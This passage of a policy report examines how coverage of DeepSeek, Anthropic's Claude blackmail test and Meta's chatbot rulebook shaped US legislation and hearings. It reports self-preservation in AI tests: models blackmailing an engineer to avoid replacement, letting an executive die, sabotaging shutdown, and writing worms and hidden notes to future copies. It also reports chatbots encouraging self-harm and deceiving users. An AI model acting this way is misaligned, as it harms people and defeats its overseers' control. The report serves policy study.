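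Feroot's finding concerned what the code could do. LaHood went further and said that DeepSeek stored Americans' data "for unidentified use by the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek openly acknowledged that it sent users' data to China, so the case for the bill did not depend on the hidden code. It did not depend on V3's cost either. Confino (2025), in *Congressman sponsoring DeepSeek ban says China has 'tried many, many' times*, likened the bill to the earlier ban on TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app, on federal devices. Coverage of V3's cost still mattered indirectly, because it helped make DeepSeek popular enough for legislators to consider a ban worthwhile.

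Governments that already had the necessary powers moved faster than Congress. By 7 February, Texas, Australia and several South Korean ministries had barred DeepSeek from official devices or systems, and Italy's data protection agency had banned it over poor privacy information. In December 2025 Congress put part of the LaHood and Gottheimer proposal into law when its annual defence policy act required the Pentagon to remove AI made by DeepSeek or High-Flyer from its systems.

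#### The chip licence and the House report

The Commerce Department has controlled exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. On 9 April 2025 it told Nvidia that selling China the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the existing limits, would require a licence. Nvidia disclosed this to investors on 15 April, saying the government was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. As with the FCC's robocall ruling, officials could act quickly because an existing law gave them the power. *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (Huot-Marchand, 2025) reports that the licence requirement cost Nvidia $5.5 billion.

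The House select committee on competition with China published its own investigation on 16 April. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), it made four findings:

- DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China.
- Its chatbot censored answers to suit the Chinese government.
- DeepSeek had very probably copied American models.
- DeepSeek relied on American chips.

Cost was not among them. If anything, the committee disputed the idea that DeepSeek was a cheap start-up. According to CyberScoop, the committee stressed that High-Flyer had put at least $420 million into DeepSeek and let it use 10,000 Nvidia chips.

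The committee wrote that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips "currently restricted" from export to China, but did not mention that some of them had previously been legal to sell there. According to the SemiAnalysis breakdown that Allen gave Congress, DeepSeek and High-Flyer had at least 30,000 H20s and 10,000 each of the H100, H800 and A100. Only the H100 had never been legal to sell to China. The H20s, half of the total, had come under the new licence rule only a week before the committee's report appeared.

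Alongside the report, the committee's leaders wrote to Nvidia asking for its customer lists and communications with DeepSeek. Mintz's *House Select Committee Publishes Report on DeepSeek* noted that Hawley's bill and two others on technology and China were still in committee.

#### The No Adversarial AI Act

In June a bipartisan group that again included LaHood proposed banning federal agencies from using any AI controlled by foreign adversaries, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism. A federal council on procurement security would list the systems covered. Moolenaar and other supporters cited concerns about national security and data. SecurityWeek mentioned DeepSeek's price only as background. The sponsors announced the bill at a committee hearing where members also asked about safety tests of American models.

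### Real gaps and old proposals

Allen's account of how DeepSeek got its chips is the best evidence that the alarm exposed real weaknesses in export controls. The 2022 rules restricted chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and data transfer speed. Officials expected Nvidia to need years to design a compliant chip. Instead, it disabled connections on finished chips, which cut their transfer speed below the limit without reducing their processing power. Former officials told Allen that the government knew by December 2022 that the rules were not working. It closed the loophole in October 2023, after a year in which Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion.

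The H800 loophole was real, but the government had closed it 15 months before the shares fell. Two other weaknesses remained. The H20 was still legal, and SemiAnalysis estimated that Nvidia had made over a million of them in nine months. Smugglers were also moving banned chips into China, and Allen told Congress that the enforcement agency had "grossly inadequate" resources. The committee recommended more money for the agency, and the April licence requirement covered the H20. DeepSeek's chief executive lent some support to the case for controls when he said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*).

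But most of the measures had existed in some form before DeepSeek became known in Washington. Chip controls dated from 2022, the device ban resembled the one on TikTok, and Hawley was returning to a proposal from 2023. As Kingdon's model predicts, the share-price fall opened a policy window, and policy entrepreneurs used it to promote remedies they already had.

The misread figure was also a poor justification for these remedies. If a company could build a model like V3 from scratch for under $6 million with 2,048 chips, chip controls would be nearly hopeless, because a smuggler could supply that many in a few shipments. Some commentators concluded that the controls had failed. The case for tightening them depends on DeepSeek having needed many more chips than it used in the final training run, as the omitted conditions imply. Legislators who wanted stricter controls therefore had good reason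 to correct the misreading, and by April some had.

News coverage probably explains when most of these proposals appeared, but it explains little of what they contained. Reports of DeepSeek's low training cost may have influenced executives and investors more than the law, and their effect on chip policy was short-lived. In July 2025 the government told Nvidia it would grant licences for the H20, and by January 2026 the Commerce Department had issued a rule allowing sales of the much more powerful H200 to non-military Chinese buyers.

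### The dispute over copying American models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely distil their own models, and DeepSeek did so with R1. The dispute is over whether it also used the outputs of American models, whose owners forbid customers from using those outputs to build competitors. If it did, the $5.6 million would also leave out what American companies had spent developing those models.

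Media reports in January 2025 said OpenAI researchers suspected that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models. American companies then told the House committee they had "high confidence" that it had. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that V3's training text came from the web and would have included AI-generated writing. Lewis Tunstall, a reviewer from Hugging Face, told *Nature*'s news team that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other laboratories' replications suggested DeepSeek's method worked well enough without copying.

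In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all said that others had tried to distil their models. According to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that in April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, complained in a memo of foreign copies that seemed to match American models "at a fraction of the cost". In January 2025 that phrase had described DeepSeek's efficiency, but it now described the results of alleged theft.

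Officials have used DeepSeek's numbers in different ways. In January 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) accepted DeepSeek's count of GPU hours. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, told the commerce secretary that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek get around the limits of its chips. As evidence, he said that Nvidia had boasted of the 2.788 million hours in "internal reporting." The sentence he quoted is in the abstract of DeepSeek's V3 paper, which had been public for 13 months.

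In a joint advisory eight months later, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) called the $5.6 million figure "misleading" because it excluded the true cost of data that DeepSeek had obtained through distillation. The agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models, and said DeepSeek had done so since at least late 2024 to train V3 and R1.

This is the government's most direct challenge to the cost story, and it is partly right, because DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure excludes the cost of data. But the agencies put no price on the distilled data, and their evidence is weak for the original V3 and R1. Most of the 12 American models they list as DeepSeek's sources, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after R1, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions of V3 and R1. The $5.6 million is for the V3 of December 2024. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough to have contributed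 to that model, but the advisory does not distinguish what DeepSeek took from those two from what it took later.

The advisory, which is not binding, recommends that American companies watch for suspicious accounts, share intelligence and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. An analyst named Qian told ASIS International, an association of security professionals, that such beliefs increasingly shape American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

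## Claude's blackmail test and a House hearing, 2025

Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model on 22 May 2025, along with a long safety-testing report called a system card. By the next day, news outlets were reporting that the model resorted to blackmail. As with DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure, the developer had published the finding together with the conditions that limited it, and reporters repeated the finding more consistently than the conditions. This time, however, Congress also heard about the finding from the developer, in testimony by Anthropic's head of policy.

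### The test

According to Anthropic's system card, testers asked Claude Opus 4 to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to planted emails. The emails implied that the company would soon replace the model with a new AI system, and that the engineer responsible was having an extramarital affair. The system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before it starts work, told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

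Claude Opus 4 often responded with a threat to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so most often when the emails implied that the new system did not share its values, but it still produced the threat in 84% of runs when the emails said that the new system had the same values and was more capable. Earlier Claude models produced the threat less often, but in a noticeable fraction of runs.

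The testers had designed the scenario so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. Anthropic found that when the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

The 84% therefore measures how often the model made threats in a scenario the testers had designed to invite them, not how often customers would encounter them. Nobody knew what proportion of working sessions resembled the test. If, for illustration, the proportion were one in a million, an 84% rate would produce 84 threats in 100 million sessions.

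Anthropic judged that the model's worrying behaviour did not add up to "a major new risk". It said that the model seldom behaved this way when its continued operation was threatened, and that it reasoned openly when it did. But the company added that a more capable model with more powerful tools implied some increase in risk.

#### The follow-up study

In June, Anthropic published a study of 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, gave these rates for the blackmail scenario:

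| Model | Developer | Share of runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

In a more extreme variant, a model could cancel an emergency alert that would have saved a company executive's life. Most of the models took actions that led to the executive's death when they faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the executive's. Anthropic called this setup "extremely contrived" and said its experiments in general had forced models into "binary choices between failure and harm". The researchers wrote that real deployments usually offer more alternatives, so a model would be more likely to find a harmless one.

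The study answers one obvious objection to the May result, that it reflected a quirk of Claude. But every model faced an artificial scenario, so the objection that the test was unrealistic remains.

### How four news outlets reported it

None of four prominent headlines said that the setting was fictional. Further down, the stories differed a good deal.

| Story | Where the reader learned that the setting was invented | Rate | Choice limited to blackmail or replacement |
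|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | In the body, which mentioned "fictional emails" | "On multiple occasions" | Not mentioned |
| BBC | In the body | "Often" | Explained |
| Nolan, in *Fortune* | In the summary under the headline | "Most" scenarios | Explained |
| Fox Business | In the subheading, which called the affair "fabricated" | 84% | Explained |

Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) gave the least complete account. It mentioned that the model had started with less drastic efforts, but not that the testers had ruled out every option except blackmail or replacement. Axios also quoted Apollo Research, an outside group that had tested an early version of the model, on the model's attempts to write self-spreading computer worms and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. It left out the end of Apollo's sentence in the system card, which says that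 the attempts would probably not have worked.

The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* explained the design well and added that, with more options, the model had favoured pleading by email. It quoted Anthropic's description of extreme responses as "rare and difficult to elicit" but left out the 84% figure. Readers needed both to see that the responses were rare in general but very common in a scenario built to produce them.

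Nolan (2025) called the test "highly contrived" in the body of *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair*, but the headline implied that a real engineer was having an affair. Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* was the only one of the four articles to print the blackmail rate, and it also said that the model "isn't afraid" to blackmail people.

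Most of these stories were accurate if read to the end. Adding the words "in test" could have made a headline accurate too. "AI system resorts to blackmail in test" is no longer than the BBC's headline.

### The hearing of 25 June 2025

The House select committee on competition with China, which had investigated DeepSeek, held a hearing on AI a month after these stories, and would have done so without the blackmail story. The official transcript, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), shows that most of the questions were about chips, energy, jobs and rivalry with China. The chairman, John Moolenaar, said in his opening statement that "We are in a new Cold War", and he and the senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, were introducing the No Adversarial AI Act that day.

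Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, raised the blackmail test at the hearing. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) called it "an extreme experimental situation" and said that nobody had yet seen the behaviour in the real world. He mentioned the fictional company but not the 84% figure, and he did not say that the model had only two options. He said the behaviour happened "in some scenarios", a mild description of a result that Anthropic had just measured at 96%.

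Clark used the test to argue for two policies. He asked Congress to pay for federal testing of AI models, including for risks like blackmail, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the Commerce Department. He also asked for stronger controls on chip exports to China, arguing that such risks were manageable "at home" but not in China. Anthropic had signed an agreement with the testing centre in August 2024, and the chip controls predated that agreement. In Kingdon's terms, Clark was a policy entrepreneur who used a new example of a problem to promote existing remedies. The blackmail example supports federal testing much more directly than it supports chip controls.

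#### Dunn's question

Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked the most direct question about the test. He cited one of Clark's "recent newsletters", which he said described an AI system trying to avoid being turned off "despite clear instructions to the contrary". Stressing that it was an experiment, he said that "Claude attempted to blackmail the chief engineer". He was concerned about "the idea that my computer could turn on me" and use his banking data. He asked, "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?"

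Clark replied, "You shouldn't be worried", and said that AI companies did this safety research, published it and increasingly worked on it with the government. He suggested that Congress make sure companies kept publishing it, and that the country study Chinese models for the same behaviour. After a further exchange about Chinese AI, Dunn said, "I am not sure I feel a lot better".

Dunn seems to have merged two experiments. His wording most likely comes from the 26 May issue of Clark's newsletter, *Import AI 414* (Clark, 2025), which summarised tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. Palisade gave models some mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down if they continued. When told to allow the shutdown, every Claude model complied, while OpenAI's Codex-mini sabotaged it in 12 of 100 runs and OpenAI's o3 in seven.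 Without that instruction, o3 sabotaged it in 79 runs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in three.

Palisade wrote that models had resisted shutdown "despite explicit instructions to the contrary", which is close to the words Dunn read out, but it was referring to OpenAI's models. That issue does not mention blackmail. Dunn described Claude as disobeying an order, but Claude had obeyed the order in Palisade's test, and Anthropic's blackmail scenario, as the system card describes it, had no instruction to accept replacement.

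The confusion is understandable because Anthropic's and Palisade's results came out within days of each other, and Fortune (2025) covered both in one article on 27 May. Dunn was also tentative, saying "I think it was ChatGPT 4, Claude".

Clark did not correct him. His claim that Americans would not find out if Chinese models behaved this way was also weak, because Anthropic had published DeepSeek-R1's blackmail rate only days earlier. Anthropic could measure that rate because DeepSeek releases its models for anyone to run. Clark gave a stronger answer when Dunn asked whether a Chinese model could behave normally for months and then change. A developer can train a model to misbehave only when it meets a particular trigger, and Clark estimated that one of Anthropic's teams would need a month to test a single model for this.

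#### Krishnamoorthi's film clip

Krishnamoorthi had opened by playing what he said was a clip from *The Matrix*, which he told the committee showed humanity fighting a "rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control". He then said that China was pushing to dominate artificial general intelligence, which he defined as AI that meets or exceeds human abilities and can act without human intervention. He added that "The nightmare scenario should be a wake-up call for Congress".

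The machines in *The Matrix* answer to no government, so the clip illustrates a danger that would remain if the United States won the race. Krishnamoorthi went on to say that nobody should release AI, American or Chinese, until it was known to be safe. He announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI systems to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people. He did not mention blackmail, but just before announcing the bill he cited as evidence a news report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing the technology.

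Later, during questions, Krishnamoorthi said Anthropic had created an AI named Alex and told it that a man named Kyle wanted to replace it. He asked whether Alex, given the chance to let Kyle die, had chosen "to save itself and, essentially, kill the human." Clark answered that the company tested its models in "edge-case scenarios" and that they sometimes took actions it then had to study. He said "Correct" when Krishnamoorthi pressed him for a yes.

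Krishnamoorthi's account of the result was fair, but it left out that the emergency was fictional and that the model's goal had also conflicted with Kyle's. Viewers who had not read the study would have had trouble telling what had happened to Kyle.

#### Where the members got their information

No member cited a news story for the blackmail test. The transcript suggests that they learned about Anthropic's research mostly from Anthropic:

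- Dunn cited Clark's newsletter and greeted Clark as someone he had met before.
- Krishnamoorthi attributed the Kyle experiment to results that Anthropic had released the previous week. The names Alex and Kyle do not appear in Nolan's report, so he or his staff had probably read the study or a fuller account of it.
- Krishnamoorthi also knew from "a previous meeting" that Clark had fed Claude diary entries and asked it what they left out.
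- All the members present had just heard Clark's opening statement.

Krishnamoorthi also used material from journalists, showing a Chicago television station's footage of a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun and the report about the bunker. His staff had run their own experiment, in which DeepSeek wrote a blog post promoting anorexia and Claude refused to.

Coverage could still have made members more interested in Clark's testimony. Mark Beall, a witness from the advocacy group AI Policy Network, said he was grateful for headlines about the race with China because they showed the country had partly woken up. Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, later recalled this as a remark about headlines on "all of the dangers of AI". He added that the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many members, then asked whether it mattered if data centres were abroad.

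#### Commentators' summaries

Some people who follow AI policy considered the hearing a breakthrough. *Congress Asks Better Questions*, a widely read blog post by thezvi, quoted the forecaster Peter Wildeford calling it the most serious discussion of artificial general intelligence in the history of Congress. Wildeford's quotations are accurate, but he wrote that Dunn asked about "an Anthropic paper" on blackmail and another on "sleeper agents". Dunn cited a newsletter and did not mention a paper. He asked whether Chinese AI could go into a "sleeper mode", and it was Clark who brought up Anthropic's research.

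The difference matters for judging influence because a congressman who has read a technical paper is better placed to question a witness than one who has read the witness's summary of somebody else's experiment. thezvi was more measured about the hearing as a whole, noting that most of it was rhetoric about beating China, and complained that Clark's answer did not explain why Dunn should not worry. The complaint is right, because publishing a problem is a reason to trust a company somewhat more but doesn't fix the problem.

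Of the 14 members who asked questions, only Dunn and Krishnamoorthi raised the experiments. When Nathaniel Moran of Texas asked about AI systems that do AI research, Clark himself mentioned blackmail once more, saying nobody would want a system that "very occasionally tries to blackmail you" to design its successor.

### Later uses of the test

*Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), the committee's written follow-up, contains the replies Clark submitted on 10 September to questions from Seth Moulton and Haley Stevens about military norms, DeepSeek, chip exports and the government's capacity to test models. Neither the questions nor the replies mentioned blackmail. Clark asked Congress to make the testing centre permanent, which went further than his request in June for investment in it. Congress has apparently not enacted Krishnamoorthi's AGI Safety Act.

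The test played a more visible part in the argument over state laws. In June 2025 Republicans in Congress were trying to bar states from regulating AI for ten years through a budget bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opened a *New York Times* opinion article with the blackmail scenario and argued for a federal transparency rule in place of the moratorium. At the hearing, Clark told Moulton, without citing the test, that states should keep the option to act if there was no federal framework. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium. Governors and state attorneys general of both parties had opposed it, so Amodei's example can't have counted for much.

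California's law on the largest AI models, signed in September 2025, requires developers to report some cases in which a model deceives them to get around controls. It excludes deception in evaluations designed to elicit it, so developers would probably not have to report a result like Anthropic's. The law does not name Anthropic's test, and such evaluations were common enough by then to explain the exclusion without it.

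A much larger audience heard about the test in November 2025, when *60 Minutes* visited Anthropic. CBS News noted in its transcript that Claude "has no thoughts or feelings", a caution missing from the programme's 2023 claims about Bengali. In the same passage, it reported that Anthropic researcher Joshua Batson and his team had found patterns of activity inside the model that they "identified as panic" when it recognised that it was about to be shut down. Viewers heard the word alongside a threat that ended "You have 5 minutes", but "panic" is the researchers' name for a pattern of numbers and does not show that the model felt anything.

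*'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that Amodei used the interview to call for heavier regulation of AI. The broadcast also included Anthropic's statement that it had made changes and that Claude no longer attempted blackmail when the company reran the test.

### Anthropic's explanation in 2026

In May 2026 Anthropic published an explanation for the blackmail. The Next Web (2026) quoted the company as saying it believed the source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". By this account, Claude had learned from many stories in which a machine facing shutdown turns on its makers, and when testers placed it in such a story, it continued the plot.

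The headline of Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) presents science fiction as Anthropic's explanation, but research and news reporting may also influence how models behave. In the 2025 system card, Anthropic wrote that transcripts from earlier published research on misbehaving models appeared to have influenced some of the goals that Claude Opus 4 stated. If so, later models could also learn how an AI behaves under threat from coverage of the blackmail test.

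The explanation makes it less likely that Claude had a settled wish to survive, but the behaviour could still do harm. If a model with access to somebody's email sent a threat because it was imitating a film, the recipient would be no better off. The explanation is also convenient for Anthropic because it traces the behaviour to other people's writing, although Anthropic chose the training text and the methods meant to correct the behaviour.

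In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested ways to change the behaviour in older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on one set of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. Training on cases closely resembling the test improved scores on that test but did not help on separate audits.

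That last result helps in judging what *60 Minutes* reported. A clean score on a famous test is weak evidence by itself, because a developer can train for the test and a model may recognise a fictional scenario and act differently in a real one. Anthropic had acknowledged the second risk in the system card. The result from training on ethical advice is more encouraging, because that training differed from the test and the improvement still carried over.

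### Whether the story misled lawmakers

The argument that the coverage misled people is strongest for those who saw only the headlines. The headlines reported a staged test as something a product had done, did not mention that the testers had removed every other option, and gave the model a motive for behavior that its developer later explained largely as imitation. The developer also had an interest in the story, because it made the company's products look powerful and its safety work look necessary.

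Even so, lawmakers learned something true from the test, whatever the motive. A model with access to private messages could find a compromising fact and use it against somebody, and models from several companies did so under the same pressure. Companies were starting to give AI systems this kind of access to email and files. Dunn's fear about his banking data was reasonable given the result, even though he had conflated the test with another experiment. The federal testing that Clark proposed was a modest response, and would have been worthwhile even if the behaviour were very rare.

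On balance, the committee was less misled than the public because both Clark and Dunn called the test an experiment, but it still received little information about the test. Clark told members that blackmail happened "in some scenarios" and later "very occasionally", while the system card reported a rate of 84% and the new study 96%. None of the 14 members asked how often the model had made the threat or what else it could have done.

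## The Reuters report on Meta's chatbot rules, 2025

On 14 August 2025, seven weeks after the House hearing, Reuters reporter Jeff Horwitz published details of an internal Meta document on what the company's chatbots could say. His report was about permissions that a company had written down for its own staff, whereas the blackmail story had been about a model's behaviour in a staged test. Within five days, ten senators from both parties had signed a letter to Meta about the report.

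Meta's document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. Employees and contractors used it to judge which replies were acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed chatbots to give false medical information and to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The reporting later won a Pulitzer Prize, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints Horwitz's articles.

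Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that the company had removed them after Reuters asked about them earlier that month. He also admitted that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently. The removal is the clearest effect of the reporting, since it happened before the public or any senator had read the story. Meta kept the rules that allowed false information and romantic role play with adults.

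A second article that day described the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man who had never fully recovered mentally from a stroke. A Meta chatbot called "Big sis Billie" had assured him that it was a real woman and given him an address. He fell while hurrying to catch a train to meet her and died three days later.

### Why a rulebook is different evidence

A reporter's test shows that a chatbot can produce a particular reply, but the company can answer that the reporter provoked it. Meta had done this a few months before the Reuters report. In April 2025 Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the company about a *Wall Street Journal* report that its chatbots held sexually explicit conversations with minors. Blackburn later read out Meta's response, in which an unnamed spokesman called this use of the product "so manufactured that it's not just fringe,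 it's hypothetical". Snap could have made the same objection to the 2023 tests of its chatbot, in which adults posed as teenagers.

Nobody could say that Horwitz had provoked the rules, because somebody at Meta wrote the examples and several departments approved them. The document was therefore evidence of a decision and not only of a malfunction. Investigators could also ask specific questions about it, such as who signed it, how long it applied and which products it covered. The programmer Willison (2025) called documents like this "some of the best documentation out there" of how such systems can be expected to behave, and wished companies would publish more of them.

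The rulebook shows what Meta permitted, but not how often a chatbot said such things to a child or how closely the training followed the rules. Meta also wrote in it that the standards did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" replies. Finding out what the chatbots did requires tests or records of real conversations.

Common Sense Media had run such tests. Its head of AI programmes, Robbie Torney, gave the Senate results from accounts registered to 14-year-olds, in person and in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* (Torney, 2025). He said that even when testers made obvious references to suicide, Meta AI gave appropriate help in only about one in five conversations. He also told senators that Meta's policy and others like it explained "exactly what we found in our testing". This was an overstatement, because the failures he described in most detail concerned suicide and eating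 disorders, while the rules Horwitz quoted about children were mostly about romance.

### The senators' letters

Two Republican senators called for an investigation the day the story ran. Josh Hawley complained that Meta had retracted the rules "only after Meta got CAUGHT", according to LeadingAge Ohio's *U.S. Senators Call for Meta Probe after Reuters Report* (2025). Marsha Blackburn supported him and used the report to press for legislation she already wanted, PYMNTS reported.

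The next day Hawley opened an investigation through the Judiciary subcommittee on crime, which he chaired. Hawley (2025) demanded every draft and version of the document, a list of the products it governed, safety reviews and incident reports, and records of who had decided to change the rules. He gave Meta until 19 September. In the letter he attributed the story only to "reports", but he gave the document's exact title and quoted from it a day after Reuters revealed it, so Reuters was clearly his source.

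The letter of 19 August from Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, and nine colleagues contains more evidence of its reliance on the Reuters reporting. Three of its ten footnotes cite Horwitz (Senator Schatz's office, 2025). They support its claims about the rules, Wongbandue's death and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who had reportedly scolded managers for launching chatbots too cautiously. About four of the letter's 11 questions follow directly from the rulebook, including one on who had approved it. The others deal with advertising, time limits, mental health referrals and research, which senators could have asked about at any time in 2025. One signatory, Michael Bennet, had written to Meta and four other companies about children and chatbots in March 2023.

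The best evidence that the concern was older than the story is a letter to Meta from Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, dated 8 September. Markey (2025) cited Reuters for the contents of the document, but repeated a request he had first made on 27 September 2023, that Meta keep minors away from its chatbots. Meta had replied in October 2023 and confirmed that it trained its models on teenagers' conversations. The Reuters report gave Markey evidence that Meta had been careless in the way he had predicted.

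### The lawsuits and the September hearing

Bereaved parents had been pressing the same issue for almost a year. Megan Garcia of Orlando, Florida, sued Character.AI, a company whose users chat with invented characters, in October 2024. Her son Sewell Setzer had died by suicide at 14 after months of conversations with the company's chatbots. Kevin Roose, who had written the column about Bing's chatbot, reported on the case in the *New York Times*, and Horwitz mentioned Garcia's lawsuit in his article. On 26 August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine of California sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, who was 16. The same day, Kashmir Hill wrote in the *New York Times* about Adam's conversations with ChatGPT.

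The Raine case became public 12 days after the Reuters story, so it did not influence the letters of 15 and 19 August. But both it and Garcia's case were a large part of the hearing that Hawley's subcommittee held on 16 September.

The first three witnesses in the Senate Judiciary Committee's official transcript, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), are parents: Garcia, Matthew Raine and a Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe. Doe said that Character.AI's chatbots had encouraged her son to hurt himself and that he was living in a treatment centre. Torney and Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association followed. All three families had sued over products made by companies other than Meta.

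In *Written Testimony*, Raine (2025) accused ChatGPT of coaching his son Adam towards suicide over several months. He told the senators that it had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam had. Senator Amy Klobuchar, citing the same testimony, pointed out that it had also referred Adam to a suicide hotline several times but had carried on when he ignored the advice. A record of a real child's conversations is stronger evidence of harm than a test, but it cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot, and no court had yet judged either family's claims.

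Hawley brought up Meta's rules only after every other senator had finished. He read out the passages and asked Garcia and Doe whether this had happened to their sons, adding, "I realize this a different company, but it's the same policy." Garcia agreed. Both mothers had described sexual messages from Character.AI's chatbots, but nobody at the hearing produced a Character.AI rulebook, so no evidence supported the claim that the two companies shared a policy.

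The subcommittee therefore began investigating Meta because of the Reuters story, but most of what the public heard came from the lawsuits. Hawley said that two Meta whistleblowers had also testified the week before about harm to children on its platforms. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described the hearing as the first major one in Congress on chatbot safety and connected it to "a spate of recent reporting", which is probably more accurate than crediting any one story.

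Two days later Hawley extended his demands to Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap, and asked Meta for more. *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), published by his office, reprints the letter, which explains that recent testimony had "expanded the investigation's scope". The companies had until 17 October to respond. Zuckerberg had declined an invitation to testify, and the subcommittee does not appear to have published what the companies sent.

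All these letters simplified their evidence a little:

| Letter | What it claimed | What the evidence was |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley, 15 August | Meta's rules allowed two admiring remarks about an eight-year-old's body | Reuters gave them as separate examples, and only one concerned an eight-year-old |
| Schatz and colleagues, 19 August | Chatbot relationships had "already had disastrous consequences", in a paragraph mostly about children | The death in the article cited was that of a 76-year-old man |
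| Markey, 8 September | Meta did not revise the rules until Reuters made them public | Meta revised them after Reuters asked about them, before the article appeared |
| Hawley, 18 September | "More than seventy percent of American children are now using AI chatbots" | Probably a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once |

Three of the four changes make the problem look bigger or Meta look worse, and Schatz's wording could leave a reader thinking that a child had died. None of the changes was needed, because the accurate version was bad enough. The last one matters most for policy, because trying a product once is different from using it regularly, and the number of regular users affects how strict a law should be.

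### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

On 11 September, four weeks after the Reuters story, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to hand over information about chatbots that act as companions. According to the FTC, the commissioners voted 3–0 to issue the orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how the companies make money from user engagement, approve characters, test for harm before and after release, and enforce age limits. Ortutay (2025) reported the orders for the Associated Press in *FTC launches inquiry into the great teenage chatbot companion problem*.

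The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b), which lets it demand documents for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Unlike the senators' letters, the orders were binding, and a company that refused could be taken to court. They required companies to provide information but not to change their products.

The announcement cites no news story. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already called for a study of companion bots, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025), and Prinstein told the Senate that his association had filed a complaint with the agency about chatbots posing as therapists. On 25 August, 44 attorneys general had written to 13 technology companies, warning that they would be held accountable for their chatbots' conversations with children. The coverage may have brought the study forward, but the evidence of its influence is weaker than for the FCC's robocall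 ruling, which cited the relevant story in a footnote.

DLA Piper warned that such studies often take years and usually end in a staff report. As of December 2026, the FTC appears not to have published one. The subpoenas it sent to Anthropic and OpenAI in October 2026 concern a different matter, as described in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and Anthropic was not among the seven companies in the 2025 study. So far, the study has therefore given the agency's staff information but has given the public nothing it can use to check the companies' claims.

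### California's law

California's legislature passed its companion-chatbot bill, SB 243, on the same day as the FTC's announcement. State senator Steve Padilla had introduced it in January 2025, more than six months before the Reuters story and three months after Garcia's lawsuit. Garcia publicly supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

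The law requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for conversations about suicide and self-harm. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is a machine, and it must take steps to keep sexually explicit material away from the user. Companies will also have to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, and people harmed by a violation can sue.

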